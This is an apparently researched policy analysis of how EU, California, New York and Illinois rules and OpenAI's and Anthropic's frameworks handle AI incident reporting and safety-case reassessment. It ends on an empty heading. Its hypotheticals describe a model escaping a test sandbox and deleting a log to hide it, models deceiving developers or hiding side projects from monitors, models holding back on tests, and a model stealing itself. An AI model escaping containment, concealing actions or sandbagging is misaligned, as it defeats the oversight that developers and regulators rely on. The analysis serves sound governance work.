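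Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but its status is unclear. The Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes this as a delay to most of the duties in Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so the delay doesn't obviously cover it, but the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Chapter III.

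A separate duty covers the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires their providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models. This duty has applied since August 2025. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with it. In Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters assume that only about 5 to 15 providers will be subject to these obligations.

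Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, turned "without undue delay" into four deadlines:

| Report within | If the model's involvement led to |
|---|---|
| 2 days | A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights |
| 10 days | A death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations |

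The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to start it. The deadlines depend more on urgency than on severity. A developer has two days to report a wrecked power grid and ten days to report a death, presumably because the authorities can still limit the damage from a grid failure.

The five-day class is unusual because it can apply before anyone is hurt. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. However, the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. A developer could therefore argue that a theft with no further consequences isn't a serious incident, though the argument looks weak because the Code explicitly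 names the theft of weights.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with nearly identical definitions. They cover "frontier models", which took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

1. someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
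2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The number 50 was a political choice, and a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives the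 threshold as more than 100 deaths.

The laws differ mainly in their deadlines:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
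| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |

(The 24-hour report goes to whichever authority is appropriate, such as the police.)

Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives California's start date. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed an amendment rewriting it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois duties on safety frameworks and audits begin a year after the reporting duty. It also argues that the three laws together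 amount to a national standard in practice.

The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the 72-hour deadline as an improvement on California's 15 days. When the deadline starts running may matter as much as its length. A Californian developer could claim that it hadn't "discovered" a critical safety incident until its lawyers decided that the event qualified, much as a US drug sponsor's 15 days start with its own determination. The amendment in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) makes this harder, because the 72 hours can also start when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses only the reasonable-belief starting point.

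### Danger without harm

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm that has already happened. Other parts of these laws cover possible harm. For example, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send summaries to the state about the risks from using their models internally.

The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, so danger alone doesn't trigger it. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and takes over the valves of a chemical plant. Because the loss of control hasn't yet caused death or injury, the wording doesn't require a report unless the model also deceived its developer, though any sensible developer would call the police anyway.

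The fourth kind, deception, requires no harm. Like the Code's rule on stolen weights, the states' rule on deception covers the loss of a safeguard. But theft and deception are different failures, so either rule can apply without the other.

The Code also defines a near miss, a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not ...". A near miss doesn't need its own report, but if a serious incident happens later, the developer's report on it must include any pattern of near misses that the developer can reasonably connect to it. Near misses can also be a reason to update the Model Report, the document in which a developer justifies a model's risks to the AI Office. The definition sets no minimum probability, and almost any malfunction could have led to a death with enough bad luck, so a developer has to choose its own cut-off before it can count near misses.

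### Three events under each rule

Suppose the same developer has three bad weeks.

In the first case, a man asks the developer's chatbot whether he can safely double his dose of a heart medicine. The chatbot says yes, and he dies. In the second, a model undergoing an internal test finds a badly configured server, reaches the internet, loads a weather page and returns to its task. In the third, an intruder uses an employee's password to copy the weights of the developer's best model, and nobody is hurt.

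| Event | Article 73 | EU Code | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death after bad advice | Ten days, if the chatbot is a high-risk system | Ten days | No report |
| Harmless escape | No report | No report of its own | No report, unless the model deceived its developer |
| Theft of weights | Probably no report | Five days | No report unless the theft leads to death or injury |

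A general-purpose chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, so Article 73 probably wouldn't cover the man's death. The Code would cover it once the developer reasonably suspected that the advice had contributed. Under the state laws, one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe, and bad advice would be hard to call a "loss of control", a phrase the laws don't define. The catastrophe threshold also counts only harm from a "single incident", so if 60 people died after 60 separate conversations, the developer could argue that no incident had killed more than one.

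Under the Code, the developer would probably have to report a cyberattack within five days if the model had also broken into another company's server. Under the state laws, the duty to report would depend on whether the model had used deception. Suppose it deleted a log entry to hide its visit to the weather page. The event is exempt if the testers designed the test to elicit such concealment. Otherwise, the developer has to make the first judgment about whether the deletion "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This is the only part of the definition that concerns what an event reveals about the model.

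The developer should report the theft within five days under the Code, because the glossary's definition of exfiltration covers a transfer by an unauthorised actor. The wording is an awkward fit, since the deadlines apply to incidents that the model's involvement "led to", and here the model was what was stolen. In the three states, the duty would arise only if, say, the thieves later used the model to attack a hospital and a patient died. By then the developer might have no way of knowing which model the thieves had used.

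California's law defines a critical safety incident more broadly in its separate chapter on whistleblowers, where a theft of model weights counts if it causes property damage. That chapter protects staff who work on the risk of such incidents, so the broader definition protects more employees, but it doesn't widen the duty to report.

The result might also change if the model stole itself. The state laws count theft by a model acting without supervision, and "property" includes intangible property. The event might qualify as harm from a catastrophic risk if the developer could show a loss of more than $1 billion, not counting any fall in its share price.

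### What the same events show about claims

Suppose the developer's safety case contains these three statements:

- Rate claim: the chatbot's advice leads to at most one death per 100 million health conversations.
- Universal claim: no model under test can reach the internet.
- Assumption: everyone who uses the best model does so through the developer's filters.

The chatbot has 300 million health conversations a year, so the rate claim allows for three deaths. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one death would be 95%, and at twice the limit it would be 99.8%. A death would be terrible, but learning that at least one occurred is almost no evidence about whether the claim is true. It scores about −0.02 on I. J. Good's measure of evidence.

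If the universal claim were true, a firewall log of the escape showing a visit to a weather page would have to be a recording error, with a chance of perhaps 0.1%. If the claim were false, such a log might have a 10% chance of appearing during the test. The escape therefore scores −2, nearly a hundred times as strong as the evidence from the death. Once an engineer confirms the log, the claim is disproved.

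The theft may matter most because it makes the assumption about filters false. Every claim that relied on them, such as a claim that novices can't get help with a cyberattack, loses that support. The developer would have to argue that the thieves can't run the model, or that it would be safe without filters.

The state laws don't necessarily require a report of any of the three events, so a regulator who relied only on those reports could miss all three. Under the Code, the regulator would learn of the death and the theft, but not necessarily the escape.

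Even when a report is required, the information most relevant to a claim can arrive last. The Code's initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the response. The root-cause analysis, which includes any safeguard failure, can come later, so the AI Office could learn of a death within ten days but not find out until months later that a filter had been down. The developer must send available updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

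### When severity is good evidence

Severity and evidence are harder to separate for the worst events. Safety cases generally claim that catastrophes are extremely unlikely, so one catastrophe is strong evidence against them. If the system in Buhl and colleagues' sketch killed 1,000 people in its first year, few people would still believe that the annual chance of this was below one in ten million. Nearly every event that crosses the states' threshold of 50 deaths or injuries will also defeat an important claim, but a reassessment triggered by that threshold would start only after dozens of people had been killed or injured.

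A severe event can also deserve an investigation even when it is weak evidence, because the possible loss is large. In the chatbot's case, the reviewers might discover that an engineer had switched off a filter that should have sent the man to a doctor. That discovery would defeat the claim that the filter was running. The reviewers would have investigated because the man died, but finding the filter switched off during a conversation about hay fever would have defeated the claim just as thoroughly.

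Finally, to test a claim about the rate of harm, someone has to count the harms. If the limit allows for three deaths a year, chance would produce eight or more only about 1% of the time. Reports under the Code could help the AI Office keep this count. The office may be well placed to do it, since Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus also made it the supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The state laws wouldn't add to the count, because they don't require reports of isolated deaths from bad advice.

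Outsiders will also find it hard to use the states' figures. California's annual public summaries, which begin in 2027, must be anonymised and aggregated, and New York and Illinois have the same rule. A researcher who reads that there were four critical safety incidents can't tell which developer's safety argument they might contradict.

### Grading incidents

Laws could sort events into several grades instead of drawing a single line between reportable and unreportable ones. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, distinguishes an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm, from an AI incident, which has led to harm, and uses "serious incident" and "disaster" for worse cases. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has sorted cases into harm events, near misses and issues, which are risks of harm that aren't imminent. The European Commission wants the EU's approach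 to align with the OECD's incident monitor and common reporting framework, so the OECD's grades could eventually influence what providers have to report.

Both schemes cover harmless events, which the state laws mostly don't. A regulator could therefore record the escape without claiming that it had hurt anyone. Grades can also be used to match effort to harm, which the Code does informally by calling for more detail in reports on more severe incidents.

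A single scale still can't show how much an event matters to a safety argument. If a regulator grades incidents from one to five by harm, the man's death might get a four and the escape a one. If the regulator raises the escape to a four because it disproves a claim about the test environment, the number no longer measures harm, and the police or the press may react as though someone had died. If the regulator instead grades the escape by its potential harm, analysts have to guess what the model would have done next. One may imagine that it would have copied itself to a server abroad, another that it would have read some more weather pages, and nobody can tell from the log who is right.

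It seems better to record an incident's harm separately from its weight as evidence. The Defeater Cards of Gohar and colleagues already have one field for severity and another for the affected claim. The escape could then be recorded as "no harm; defeats the claim that no model under test can reach the internet", and the death as "one fatality; within the stated rate, cause under investigation". A regulator could use the harm entry to decide how quickly to respond and the claim entry to decide what to ask the developer to re-examine.

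### The case for a simple line

A plain harm threshold has two large advantages over a rule that developers must report only events that "defeat a claim". It is quick to apply, since an employee on night duty can find out whether someone has died without reading a safety case. It is also hard to evade, because a documented death leaves little to dispute. Under a claim-based rule, a developer can reword the claim or spend a month debating whether the event was relevant, as some nuclear contractors did when they waited for information to become "mature".

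A high threshold also keeps the number of reports manageable. An analysis by the California State Assembly says incident reporting is meant to ensure that "severe or high-risk events" are tracked and addressed in time, and a large number of trivial reports would make that harder.

The existing thresholds are less simple than this argument assumes. DLA Piper notes that the AI Act leaves many terms in its definition vague or undefined, and that industry has widely criticized this. If an AI system cuts off a city's electricity for nine hours and the power then comes back, the disruption is serious, but it is unclear whether it counts as "irreversible". Causation is even harder to establish. The man's death certificate doesn't show whether he would have doubled his dose without the chatbot, or whether the extra dose killed him.

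The best arrangement is probably a simple harm threshold for urgent reports and a separate, slower duty to compare harmless events with the safety case. The state laws contain something close to that slower duty, but outside their incident rules. All three prohibit a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A published claim can violate this prohibition even if nobody has been harmed.

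Suppose the developer's published safety framework says that models under test can't reach the internet. The visit to the weather page didn't require a report. But if the developer repeats that claim in its next framework after its engineers have confirmed the log, it may be making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but the developer would have difficulty arguing that by then. In California, only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The Attorney General would first have to learn about the escape.

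## Reassessment clauses in the EU Code and developers' frameworks

The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting incidents and, separately, a slower duty to reassess models. A developer that has signed the Code must reassess a model when it has reason to believe that its justification for the model no longer holds, even if the model has hurt nobody. OpenAI's own framework mostly follows the Code but is looser in several places, while Anthropic's relies more on scheduled reassessments than on ones triggered by events.

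### Listing the defeaters in advance

A signatory to the Code must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. Measure 7.2 of the Code's safety chapter, which Samwald and colleagues drafted, requires the report to justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Systemic risks are the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons. The report must also state the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold.

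These conditions are defeaters that the developer has to name before anything goes wrong, much as the reviewers of the Gemini case wanted. Suppose a developer releases a coding model and argues that the risk of cyberattacks is acceptable because:

- its filters block at least 95% of requests for attack code;
- the model can't score above 40% on a suite of hacking exercises;
- customers can't connect the model to the internet.

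It could then list three conditions: the filters block less than 95% in a weekly test, anyone scores above 40%, or a product gives the model a web browser. An employee could check each one quickly. A condition such as "the safeguards are no longer adequate" would be useless, because the developer would have to redo the whole assessment to know whether it had been met.

An AI developer may be tempted to keep its list of conditions short or vague, because listing more conditions creates more occasions on which it must update its report. A drug sponsor has the opposite incentive, to pad its list of expected reactions. The words "reasonably foreseeable" give some protection against omissions, since the AI Office can object that a missing condition was easy to foresee.

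### When an event "materially undermines" the justification

Measure 7.6 requires an update if the developer has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined the justification. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds. This table pairs each one with an invented event for the coding model.

| Grounds in the Code | Event | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
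| A condition listed in the Model Report has come true | The filters block only 91% of requests in the weekly test | Rebuts the claim about the filters |
| The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially | The developer lets the model use ten times as much computing power per answer | Undercuts the old test scores |
| The model's use or integration into AI systems has changed or will change materially | Power companies start using the model to run their control software | Undermines an assumption about who uses the model |
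| Serious incidents or near misses have occurred with this model or a similar one | A competitor's model escapes from the same kind of test environment | Weakens the claim that the environment contains the model |
| Other developments suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate | Researchers find that models recognise the hacking exercises and hold back | Undercuts the test scores |

(Propensities are what a model tends to do, and affordances are the tools and access it has.)

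The trigger is based on defeaters because it depends on how an event affects the developer's argument. Harm matters only as one possible sign that the argument has failed. When the model escaped from an internal test and loaded a weather page, that alone didn't require a report under any of the incident rules. Under Measure 7.6, the developer would still have to ask whether its justification relied on models under test being unable to reach the internet.

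Two of the examples go further than comparable rules in other industries. The Code counts incidents with a "similar model", so a developer has to monitor failures of its competitors' models. It also counts a materially better evaluation method, whereas nuclear contractors don't have to consider declaring a PISA merely because they have adopted a new method. The Code's approach suits a field in which tests improve quickly, since a model that looked safe last year may not look safe under newer methods.

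The example about near misses is less clear. The more sensible reading is that a near miss is a ground for an update only if it gives the developer reason to doubt the justification. If every near miss counted, as the literal wording implies, a developer that recorded 200 a year would have to update its Model Report almost four times a week, which the drafters can't have intended. The Code also supports the narrower reading by asking signatories to interpret every measure in light of its objective, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. But Measure 1.3 counts incidents and near misses only if they are "likely to indicate" that a model's risks are unacceptable, and a strict reader could infer that the drafters left those words out of Measure 7.6 on purpose.

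"Reasonable grounds to believe" is also a fairly high threshold for starting an inquiry. A developer with a 5% suspicion that its filters have stopped working doesn't have reasonable grounds to believe that they have, though a quick check would be well worth doing. Measure 1.2 partly fills this gap by requiring lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that the developer chooses and justifies. These could be dates, amounts of further training, or increases in the number of users. The developer must also monitor the model after release and investigate further if the test or monitoring results warrant it.

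### What follows from the trigger

For an update, the developer must repeat its full risk assessment, which means identifying the systemic risks, analysing each one, and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again. It can reuse parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. If the coding model's filters fall to 91%, for example, the developer has to redo its estimate of the risk from cyberattacks, but it can probably keep its analysis of biological weapons, unless the same filters block those requests too.

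The Code's timetable for updates is loose. The developer should finish an update "within a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for it, but must finish before releasing any deliberate change to the model. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the confirmed update, or in some cases up to 15 more if it sends an interim version. The AI Office could therefore receive an incident report months before it learns whether the developer still considers the model's risks acceptable.

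Measure 7.6 doesn't require precautions during a reassessment, so an AI developer can keep selling the model, whereas a nuclear contractor must put the facility in a safe condition while it evaluates a PISA. Measure 4.2 does require action, which can include withdrawing the model, but only once the developer has determined that the risks are unacceptable or can foresee that they soon will be. The developer should be able to foresee this on the first day if the filters have failed completely, but it may need the full assessment to find out if they have slipped from 95% to 91%.

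The Code also requires developers to send the AI Office an updated Model Report for their most capable models at least every six months, even if no event has required one. A model is exempt if it hasn't changed, if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if it counts as similarly safe to or safer than a reference model.

### Reassessing the method as well as the model

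A Model Report usually covers one model, whereas a developer's Framework describes how it manages systemic risk across all its models. Measure 1.3 requires the developer to assess its Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined, or will materially undermine, the Framework's adequacy or the developer's adherence to it.

Suppose the coding model's filters fell to 91% because an engineer installed a faulty update. The claim about the filters is now false, so the Model Report needs revising. If the Framework required someone to test the update and nobody did, the developer also failed to follow the Framework. If the Framework didn't require a test, it may be inadequate. But if the filters fell to 91% because attackers invented a new technique, the Framework may be adequate, in which case only the Model Report needs to change.

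A Framework assessment must also consider how the developer expects to build, release and use its models over the next 12 months. A developer that plans to let its models run their own training should therefore ask, before it starts, whether its methods would still work.

Measure 1.3's narrower wording about incidents could miss some procedural failures. For example, a developer might forget a required evaluation, release the model, and later find that it would have passed. This mistake reveals a weakness in the developer's procedures but doesn't indicate that any model's risks are unacceptable, so it doesn't match the example about near misses. The developer would have to rely on the general test, which covers failures of adherence.

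### OpenAI's version, line by line

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), is the company's main document under California's law and the public summary of its Framework under the Code. Its clause on updating Model Reports follows Measure 7.6 closely enough to compare the two line by line.

| | EU Code | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General test | Reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification | The same |
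| Listed conditions | An update if one comes true | Not among the examples |
| Changes to the model | Capabilities, propensities or affordances, for example through more training, new tools or more computing power | Capabilities, through further training |
| Changes in use | Use or integration into AI systems changes materially | Use, or integration into OpenAI's systems, materially increases risk |
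| Incidents | Serious incidents or near misses, with this model or a similar one | A serious incident |
| Faulty or outdated evaluations | Grounds for an update | Not among the examples |
| Every six months | Send an updated report | Determine whether to update |
| Excused if the model is stable | Capabilities, propensities "and/or" affordances have not changed | Capabilities have not materially changed |
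| Excused if a better model is coming | The developer will release it in less than a month | OpenAI plans to release it in less than a month |

The missing examples have a limited effect because OpenAI keeps the general test, so a near miss that materially undermined its justification would still require an update. The fuller version of its Framework may also contain the other examples, and OpenAI is bound by the Code's wording for as long as it relies on the Code. But examples influence what people look for. An employee who consults OpenAI's text after a harmless escape will find only "a serious incident" and may well conclude that the clause doesn't apply.

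OpenAI documents the foreseeable conditions under which its justification "may no longer hold", as Measure 7.2 requires, but it doesn't list the occurrence of those conditions as a reason to update the Model Report. OpenAI could therefore write down a good set of defeaters that nobody is responsible for monitoring.

The six-month clause is a bigger departure because OpenAI has changed a rule instead of leaving out an example. Suppose a model's score on the hacking exercises rises by six points every six months through small updates, and OpenAI regards ten points as material. OpenAI would have to send a new report after six months under the Code, but under its own clause it could wait a year, until the score had risen by 12 points. Small changes still add up, because OpenAI measures the change since it last updated the report, so the delay can't continue indefinitely.

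The Code's existing exemption for models that are similarly safe or safer seems a better way to excuse trivial changes than the word "materially", because it is based directly on safety. There is still a reasonable defence of "materially", since developers adjust their released models all the time and a rule that treated a corrected spelling habit the same as a new skill at hacking would almost never excuse anyone.

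OpenAI's exemption also considers only capabilities. Giving a model a web browser may not change its skills, but it lets the model do more with them. The "and/or" in the Code could justify this omission if it excuses a developer when any one of the three has stayed the same, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the Code's instruction to interpret its measures in light of their purpose. It would excuse a developer whose model had become much more deceptive but no more skilled.

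The difference between "will release" and "plans to release" matters if a plan changes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back to meet its safety standards. A developer could skip an update because it planned to replace a model within a month, then hold back the replacement. The old model would still be the developer's best on the market, and its report would be out of date.

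Some of OpenAI's other clauses are more cautious. OpenAI may run lighter evaluations if it has reason to believe that a model's risk profile "may" have materially changed, a lower threshold than the one for an update. It also treats its own capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. A hobbyist who beats OpenAI's score therefore doesn't contradict its claims, but the result could still show that the company's safety margin was too small.

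OpenAI doesn't name who decides whether to update a Model Report. Its legal function oversees updates to the framework itself and considers which factors, including "other incidents affecting the industry", call for an early assessment. The company presents material changes to a board committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary, and publishes a log of them within 30 days. Lawyers are well placed to notice a new law, but they probably need an engineer to tell them that a competitor's accident has undermined one of OpenAI's own assumptions.

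### The Preparedness Framework and its replacement

OpenAI also manages severe risks through its Preparedness Framework, which covers practices beyond its legal duties. The current version dates from 15 April 2025. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI still used the April 2025 version on 1 September to place Astra at the Critical level, and it does not seem to have published a replacement yet.

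An early commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't state how much assurance OpenAI needs, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This also matters for reassessment, because without a stated level nobody can tell how much confidence in a safeguard OpenAI can lose before it has to act. If OpenAI had promised 99% confidence that a safeguard works, for example, an event that lowered its confidence to 95% would clearly require a response.

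In its November post, OpenAI described a newer process that may become part of the replacement. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases. The two reviews are a good time to check old claims against recent events, since a model that behaves badly in research can be held back. But no stage follows public release, so these reviews can't replace a rule about events after release.

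### Anthropic's calendar

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, appears to be Anthropic's latest. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some of those it uses internally. Between reports, it must publish an analysis of an individual model in two situations:

- it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public;
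- it determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every such model, in which case it has 30 days.

Both triggers compare one model with other models, rather than comparing an event with something Anthropic has claimed. Suppose Anthropic publishes an analysis concluding that a model can't hide much from its monitors, and engineers later discover that the model has been hiding side projects for weeks. Anthropic has already deployed the model, so the trigger for public deployment doesn't apply. The trigger for internal models is ambiguous. Read literally, it doesn't apply either, because the model is itself one of those whose risks Anthropic has analysed, and its risks can't exceed its own. It would make more sense to read the trigger as covering risks that exceed Anthropic's previous estimate. The Responsible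 Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls on how to interpret the policy.

If neither trigger applies, Anthropic can wait until the next Risk Report to disclose the discovery. Each report describes Anthropic's models as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. If the engineers made their discovery the day after a coverage date, Anthropic could leave it out of the report published a month later and publish the next one six months after that, so the public might wait about seven months to learn of it. Anthropic could publish sooner, and it says in the policy that it would strongly consider pausing development or deployment for safety even where no commitment requires it.

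Anthropic has to analyse its deployed models again in regular reports at least every six months, even if the models haven't changed. It may therefore catch a problem that has built up slowly, with no single event large enough to count as material, when a developer waiting for a trigger would not.

If Anthropic starts using an in-scope model internally between two Risk Reports, the next report must also discuss whether that decision still looks reasonable in light of any "noteworthy new information". For example, if Anthropic deploys a model internally in March and discovers in April that the model can evade a monitor, a Risk Report published in May must reconsider the March decision. This clause applies only to decisions about internal use that a Risk Report wouldn't otherwise review, so it wouldn't require Anthropic to reconsider a public release because of the same discovery. A separate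 clause requires each report to discuss noteworthy changes in Anthropic's safeguards, including temporary ones, so a report could include a filter that was off for a weekend.

The appendices don't add a requirement to reassess after an incident. Appendix A sets out what Anthropic will do depending on its competitors. For example, if it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Appendix B explains why Anthropic no longer lists the specific controls that future models will need. It found such lists "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should make.

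Anthropic covers the legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance frameworks, so a trigger written to satisfy a regulator would belong there. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its main policy and contains nothing binding on internal deployments. If Calvin is right, that framework wouldn't help much with the discovery about hidden side projects, at least when only Anthropic's staff use the model.

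Anthropic could add a defeater-based trigger fairly easily, because its *Risk Report* (August 2026) already divides its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Claim 7 is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. The report also lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. These limitations are close to the foreseeable conditions that Measure 7.2 requires. Anthropic would only have to promise an analysis within 30 days of determining that one of the numbered claims no longer holds.

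### Who uses "material new information"

The phrase "material new information" doesn't appear in the Code's commitments, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* or Anthropic's policy. A general duty to reassess a model after such information would cover incidents, outside research and changes in the model. The closest wording is "materially undermined", which the Code and OpenAI use. It is narrower in one respect, because information that makes a model look safer can be material to a decision but can't undermine a justification.

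The phrase "noteworthy new information" in Anthropic's policy is the closest match in wording, but it applies to the fewest decisions. The policy uses "material" elsewhere, but not as a reason to reassess a model. Google DeepMind's statement about updating safety cases when necessary is similar in substance but sets no standard for "necessary".

The texts also differ in who applies the words, how fast, and who sees the result.

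| | EU Code | OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Anthropic's policy 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Materially undermined justification, with five examples | The same test, with three examples | More capable or riskier models |
| Regular review | Every six months, with exemptions | A decision every six months on whether to update | A new report every three to six months |
| Who decides | The developer, subject to checks by the AI Office | Nobody named for Model Reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
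| Deadline | A reasonable time, or before releasing a deliberate change | None stated for Model Reports | 30 days after a determination about an internal model |
| Publication | Full report to the AI Office, and a public summary if necessary | Details in documents published when a model launches | Public report with redactions |

### Should the wording be open?

The advantage of open wording such as "materially undermined" is that it can cover unforeseen events, like the office assistant's notes in a shared folder. A developer that had to respond only to listed conditions could ignore them.

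The general test also makes the rule harder to game. Suppose the coding model's filters are about to fall below 95% on the weekly test, and an engineer removes some of the hardest requests from it. The rate stays at 95.2%, so the listed condition is not met. Under the general test, the developer still has reasonable grounds to doubt its justification, because it knows the rate stayed up only because hard requests were removed.

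Anthropic's experience with fixed rules gives some support to this defence. Anthropic (2026) reports that it completed one round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit so that it could improve their quality. In a 2024 revision, it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one encouraged rushed work. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, which it thought could miss new risks or set off alarms too early.

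Anthropic could admit to being three days late only because its policy set a specific time limit rather than "a reasonable amount of time". A fixed limit may be useful even if it is slightly wrong, because it lets outsiders see when a developer has missed it.

The main objection to open wording is that the developer interprets it. The developer also bears the burden of the reassessment, which may delay a product or produce an embarrassing report. OpenAI may have added "materially" to the six-month exemption in an honest attempt to make the rule workable, but the change also reduces OpenAI's own duties. At Pantex, whether the contractor declared a PISA effectively depended on similar discretion over "mature" information, despite government oversight.

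Developers can also fail to recognise that a threshold is near. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report from November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it hadn't always immediately noticed significant accelerations in its own model development and might fail to notice in time in future. If a deadline starts when Anthropic "determines" something, a late determination also delays the deadline, even if everyone acts in good faith.

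A numerical threshold wouldn't entirely remove this problem. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February 2026, first because readers could take it to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. In July, it decided that the threshold wouldn't be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much, leaving the overall rate of progress unchanged. That may be the right definition, but Anthropic still had to decide what should count as a doubling.

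The Code limits the developer's control over interpretation more than the companies' own policies do. Signatories must read it in accordance with the AI Office's guidance. They must also record the key decisions in their risk assessments and give these records to the AI Office on request, which should include any important decision not to update a report. A developer must usually give independent evaluators free access to its most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator who gets the coding model to score 60% can therefore publish the result, which would make it awkward for the developer to claim that its old limit of 40% still held.

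Outside evaluators who work inside a company could help too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to have access similar to an employee's. They might see a near miss that never reaches a Risk Report and ask why nobody reopened the safety argument. He also wants legislation to include such evaluators, along with testing and auditing. Their access makes it harder for a company to keep a convenient interpretation private, though it doesn't by itself give them the power to order a reassessment.

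Open wording seems worth keeping for unforeseen events, if developers must record how they apply it. A developer could log every serious incident, near miss and listed condition that came true, with a sentence explaining why each did or didn't undermine the justification. A developer with 200 near misses a year would write about 100 entries every six months, which is a small task next to a full risk assessment. The AI Office could then read the log with the regular update and question any entries that looked too convenient.

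The public would still have difficulty checking. The Code requires a published summary only if it is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and the summary only has to outline the assessment results and the safeguards. It doesn't have to include the conditions under which the developer said its justification would fail. A researcher who discovers that the coding model's filters block only 91% of requests may have found one of those conditions without any way of knowing it.

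## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: finding the safeguard that failed

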